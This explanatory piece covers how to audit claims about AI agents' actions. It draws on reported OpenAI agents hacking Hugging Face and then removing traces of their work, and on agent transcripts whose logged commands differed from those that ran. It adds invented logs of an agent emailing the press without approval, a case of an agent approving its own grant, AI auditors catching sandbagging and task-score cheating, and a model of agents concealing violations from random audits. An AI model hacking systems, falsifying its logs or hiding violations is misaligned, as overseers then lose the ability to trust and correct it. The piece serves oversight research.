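Hugging Face corrected its account several times after publishing it. Dubach reports that it first changed how long it said the attack had lasted. The recovered activity covered about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half. It also weakened its claim that the datasets the agents took contained answers to the benchmark, describing only an apparent connection instead.

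Other corrections concerned who was involved. Hugging Face clarified that the attack hadn't compromised Modal, the cloud company whose customer was running the outside sandbox. It also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the program on the sandbox. Forlini calls the change about Modal a quiet update, but the article's edit history is public, and Dubach links to two of the edits. Investigators should date every correction and keep the old wording, because other people may already have acted on it.

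METR's review also left questions open. The reviewers couldn't run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and events after 13 July were outside their scope. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, the removals weren't important to its conclusions. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

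A month later, other researchers reconstructed the incident from public evidence alone in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They report many behaviours that earlier accounts hadn't covered, including agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

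Dubach sorts claims about the incident into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected, and Hanna's company could do the same. It might list as confirmed that the mail server accepted the email at 16:12 with the agent's credential, and as assessed that the supplier's message prompted the agent to accept the price. It might have to list as unknown whether Hanna had meant to let the agent accept prices at all.

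## Checking a claim that every action is logged and approved

After the dispute over the price rise, the supplier might ask Hanna's company how it controls its agent, and the company might answer that a person approves every external email. The supplier couldn't test that answer, because the company hasn't specified whether a click in the agent's own chat window counts as approval, whether one approval can cover twenty emails, what period the claim covers, or which records could disprove it.

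Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone checks it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" would fail because it names no policy and no records. Similarly, the international assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

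### Rewriting the claim

Zhao works through an invented example, in which a firm's agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. A simplified version of Zhao's worksheet for that claim looks like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved beforehand |
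| Actions and period | All messages carrying an attachment that went from the agent to recipients outside the firm during March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | Every delivery in the gateway's log must match an approved grant in the server's log |

The new claim, that every email in this scope met version 3 of P-7, is much narrower than the original. Emails without attachments are out of scope, so if Hanna's company used the same policy, its agent could send an email saying only "We accept the new price" without approval and the claim would still be true. Zhao advises companies to keep the worksheet with the public claim, which would let a supplier notice the exclusion.

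The firm and the auditor should agree on what counts as approval before either looks at the records. Otherwise, a firm that found an email sent without approval could then decide that chat confirmations are enough.

The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email in scope broke the policy. It is supported if they show that every email in scope was captured and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

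### Five states of the evidence

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. This is useful to know, but the configuration doesn't record the emails the agent sent, so the auditor can't determine from it whether every action in March was logged and approved.

The logs then arrive. For an email on 4 March, three separately written records agree:

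```
grant log   10:02:11  g-5531 approved by alvarez  attachment=9f2c...
agent log   10:02:14  send_email  grant=g-5531    attachment=9f2c...
gateway     10:02:15  delivered                   attachment=9f2c...
```

The recipient is also the same in all three, so this email met the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor still has to match every other delivery in the same way.

On 6 March the agent sent a document to a press address:

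```
agent log   15:40  send_email  to=press@example.net  attachment=41ab...
                   confirmed in chat by alvarez
gateway            delivered   to=press@example.net  attachment=41ab...
grant log          no matching grant
```

The agent's interface wrote the line about the chat confirmation, and a chat confirmation isn't a grant under P-7. If the grant log is complete, this email alone contradicts the March claim.

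P-7 allows approvals given in advance, so the grant log has to be complete from the earliest time the server could have issued a grant still valid on 6 March. If the log is missing an hour from 5 March, the verdict might have to change to undecidable. The verdict is only about approval as P-7 defines it. Alvarez may well have read the document and wanted the press to have it, in which case a person did approve the email in the everyday sense.

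For another email, the firm lost the part of the server's log that could have contained the grant, so the verdict for that email is undecidable.

Finally, the auditor checks the agent log. Its hash chain and signature both verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the agent log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The firm could also have removed the entry and signed the log again, since no outsider holds a checkpoint.

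The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 covers only emails that the agent sent, and the shared account doesn't show who sent this one. The verdict is therefore undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's client identifier, shows who sent it. If nobody but the agent could use the account, the email would contradict the claim.

None of the five states supports the March claim. Supporting it would require complete gateway and grant logs, with a matching grant for every delivery. A program could do the matching in seconds, even for thousands of emails.

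A firm that has broken its own policy may have a motive to lose its logs, because it would prefer a verdict of "undecidable" to one of "contradicted". Zhao advises reporting the lost log separately, but this helps only if somebody acts on the report. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information for others to use and don't guarantee accountability. The supplier could write the record-keeping into its contract, so that losing the grant log would itself be a breach.

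### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, each with a valid grant. At least two histories fit this log:

| | Emails sent | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | a and b, both with grants | a, b |
| Hidden violation | a and b with grants, c without one | a, b |

Any check that uses only the log must return the same verdict whether or not the agent sent c, because the log is identical in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a check that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

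The same argument applies to any log that only the audited party writes, however long it is. A verdict of "supported" is wrong if the claim is false. Even if the claim is true, the log would look the same if the agent had sent one more email without a grant and left it out. The auditor can't rule out that possibility by reading the log more carefully or using a better AI model.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help either, because c was never among the entries they cover. Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and tracing it into the company's books. For the agent's emails, the outside source is the gateway's log.

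Zhao proves a similar result for approvals. Suppose the server's log names the recipient of an approved email but not the attachment. Alvarez may have approved sending the lawyer a summary, and the agent may then have attached the client list. The server's entry would be the same if Alvarez had approved the client list, so no check can support the claim that a person approved what the agent sent.

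Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the records establish that the agent sent the press email, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then the agent acted without approval and the claim is false. Records about other emails can't change that, so it doesn't matter if some of them are missing.

The agent's log is therefore better evidence against the firm than for it. An entry for the press email helps show that the agent sent it, but the lack of an entry for a fifth email is almost no evidence that the agent didn't send one.

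### When the assumptions fail

These proofs assume that the gateway and the authorization server are honest and accurate, and that the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents them. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent. The proposed test would plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened log, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

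In Zhao's model, another team at the same firm can run the gateway. That is reasonable for an internal check, but a supplier in a dispute with the firm may not trust either team. Even an honest team can run faulty software, as Microsoft did when Copilot's audit log left out files that Copilot had read. Test emails would reveal some of these faults, much as Datadog's test changes did in Copilot Studio.

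Another assumption in the model is that an approval recorded under Alvarez's account came from Alvarez. If the agent can use Alvarez's signed-in browser, it might approve its own grant. This is probably the most dangerous assumption, because the three records would still agree and the auditor would support a false claim without seeing anything wrong in the logs.

An independent record is necessary to support the claim, but Zhao doesn't show that it is sufficient. The gateway must also be impossible to bypass. If the agent can send a document through a personal webmail account or a file-sharing site, the gateway's log will be accurate but incomplete. The claim that every external action is logged has the same weakness, because an action can avoid both the agent's log and the gateway's.

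The auditor can reduce this risk by trying to send a test email through each route that is supposed to be closed. If every attempt fails, that is good evidence that those routes are closed, but a route nobody thought of could still be open.

The argument against relying on the agent's log assumes that the log contains no invented entries. This assumption is false for some agents, because METR found test entries in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents that showed one command when a different one had run. Dropping the assumption strengthens the argument. More sequences of actions could then have produced the same log, so it is even harder to justify treating the log as support for the claim that every action is logged and approved.

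Contradictions are more vulnerable to invented log entries. In Zhao's example, the gateway shows that the press email left the agent's account, but people may also use that account, so only the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If the harness can invent entries, a person might have sent the email and the harness might have logged it as the agent's. A firm has little reason to incriminate its own agent, but an employee might do so to hide their own actions. To be safe, the auditor should get the sender's identity from the gateway or from a credential that only the agent has.

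### How independent the auditor must be

Zhao's method covers who writes the records but leaves out the independence of the person or program that reads them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading it on three scales from 0 to 3. The principal scale concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate scale matters when the auditor is itself an AI system, and concerns how many technical components it shares with the agent, such as the model, the tools and the hosting. The evidence scale concerns who could have altered or invented the records without detection. In simplified form:

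| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A different vendor's model and tools | Signed records with outside checkpoints |
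| 3 | An outside party that somebody else appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator's auditor who ran the company's own model on the agent's own summary would get 3 for working for the regulator, 0 for the model and 0 for the summary, so the overall grade would be 0. If a vendor won't reveal which model the auditor uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, has to sign the opinion.

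By these rules, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably get a grade of no more than 1. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor carried it out, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the investigators left most of the reading to one of the models under investigation. They still learned a great deal, so an audit with a low grade can be useful, though the grade is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

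The evidence scale does not measure whether a record is complete, a gap similar to the problem with Zhao's fourth email. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded hashes of thousands of web pages. In 74 cases, its software stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. Those hashes were correct, and the company could have had them signed and witnessed, but they may have covered only the beginning of each page. The protocol therefore requires every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out.

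### What the grading model assumes

The case for the substrate scale is that similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent that checks invoices and a second AI system that audits it each miss 10% of faults. If p is that miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

```
probability that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

If the first check and the audit each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses are perfectly correlated, they miss the same 10%, so the audit adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, which would let about 5% of faults past both checks. But those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

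The paper models an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In two of four fault classes, the team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, and in the other two it finds and reports none. With an outside firm, a different vendor's model, fixed-rule checks and hardware-backed records, the figure is at least 77.3% in every class.

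Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the inputs to these calculations and didn't measure them. They assume that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family share a cause with the first agent's misses, so the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the auditor catches, which means that only 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. With other inputs they consider plausible, this result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% figure falls to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about what the fixed-rule checks achieve.

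The zeros instead come from an assumption in the model, which is that only tamper-evident records let an auditor find either of the two classes, an operator rewriting the log or secret cooperation between the two agents. This assumption seems right for a rewritten log that has no second copy.

The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find on their own, which would make an ordinary internal audit look worse than it is. It assigns no penalty to false alarms. In one comparison, an internal team with a different model and better records outperforms an outside firm that has a higher overall grade. Auditors should therefore publish all three grades, not only the lowest. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the percentages as expected detection rates for any real system.

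For the claim about external emails, the substrate scale is the least important of the three. A short program can match deliveries to grants without a language model, so it shares no model with the agent. The two could still share a faulty connection to the mail gateway or a wrong definition of "external". Hanna's supplier should care more about who runs the program and who could have altered the two logs.

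Which model the auditor uses matters more when a rule depends on meaning, such as a rule against revealing anything that identifies a customer. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had labelled. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of an agent cheating on a task's scoring and about 80% of cases of an agent hiding its abilities. Researchers had produced most of the hidden-ability cases by instructing a model to underperform.

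These figures are measurements, unlike those from the grading model, but they come from benchmark tasks, not office email. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not where it's important to catch nearly every case. Checking a claim about "every" email requires that thoroughness. Hall and Thompson haven't yet answered whether a model can fairly audit other models from the same company.

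### Rare audits chosen at random

Some checks need a person, such as asking Alvarez what the approval screen showed, and nobody will do that for 5,000 emails. An auditor could instead pick 300 at random from the gateway's log. If all 300 comply, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the emails broke the policy. Almost 50 emails could still have broken it, so the sample can't support a claim about every email.

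Random audits might also discourage violations in the first place. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study this with an economic model. It is a theoretical result, and they didn't measure how any agent responds to audits. The agent in the model chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and also chooses how much effort to put into hiding an unauthorized one. In simplified form, an audit policy deters the agent if this holds for every method of concealment:

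```
chance of audit × chance the evidence survives × penalty
        >  gain from the violation − cost of concealing it
```

Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to the agent, and the company audits one action in a hundred. If the agent can't hide anything, a penalty of more than 1,000 points will deter it. If it can give up 2 points to halve the chance that an audit finds evidence, the penalty has to exceed 1,600. A person could rarely pay a fine so much larger than the gain, but the developer of an AI agent writes the training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes.

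If the agent can erase all the evidence for the same 2 points, the left side is zero and the right side is 8. No penalty would then deter the agent, even if the company audited every action.

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be adjustable, not capped at the loss of the task's reward. If evidence is easy to erase, the remaining options are to preserve it better, make concealment harder, or make violations less attractive, for instance by giving the agent partial credit for stopping when it can't finish a task properly.

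The condition about advance knowledge matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the agent in the example can't hide evidence but can give up 1 point to find out whether an audit is coming. It can then break the rules only when no audit is coming, so a bigger penalty makes no difference. The company would have to audit at least 90% of actions to remove the benefit of finding out.

More auditing can also make the agents it doesn't deter work harder to hide violations, so a smaller share of those agents may get caught. If Hanna's company doubled its audits and found fewer violations, the agent might be behaving better or hiding more.

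The model assumes that the agent weighs penalties against gains, but Gans and Holden accept that a formal penalty won't necessarily change how an AI agent ranks its actions. The model also lets the agent's developer set the penalties. Hanna's company only rents the agent, so it can do little to penalize it beyond switching it off. The company has more control over the other two conditions. It can keep the evidence on a gateway that the agent can't edit, and it can wait until the emails have gone out before choosing which ones to audit.
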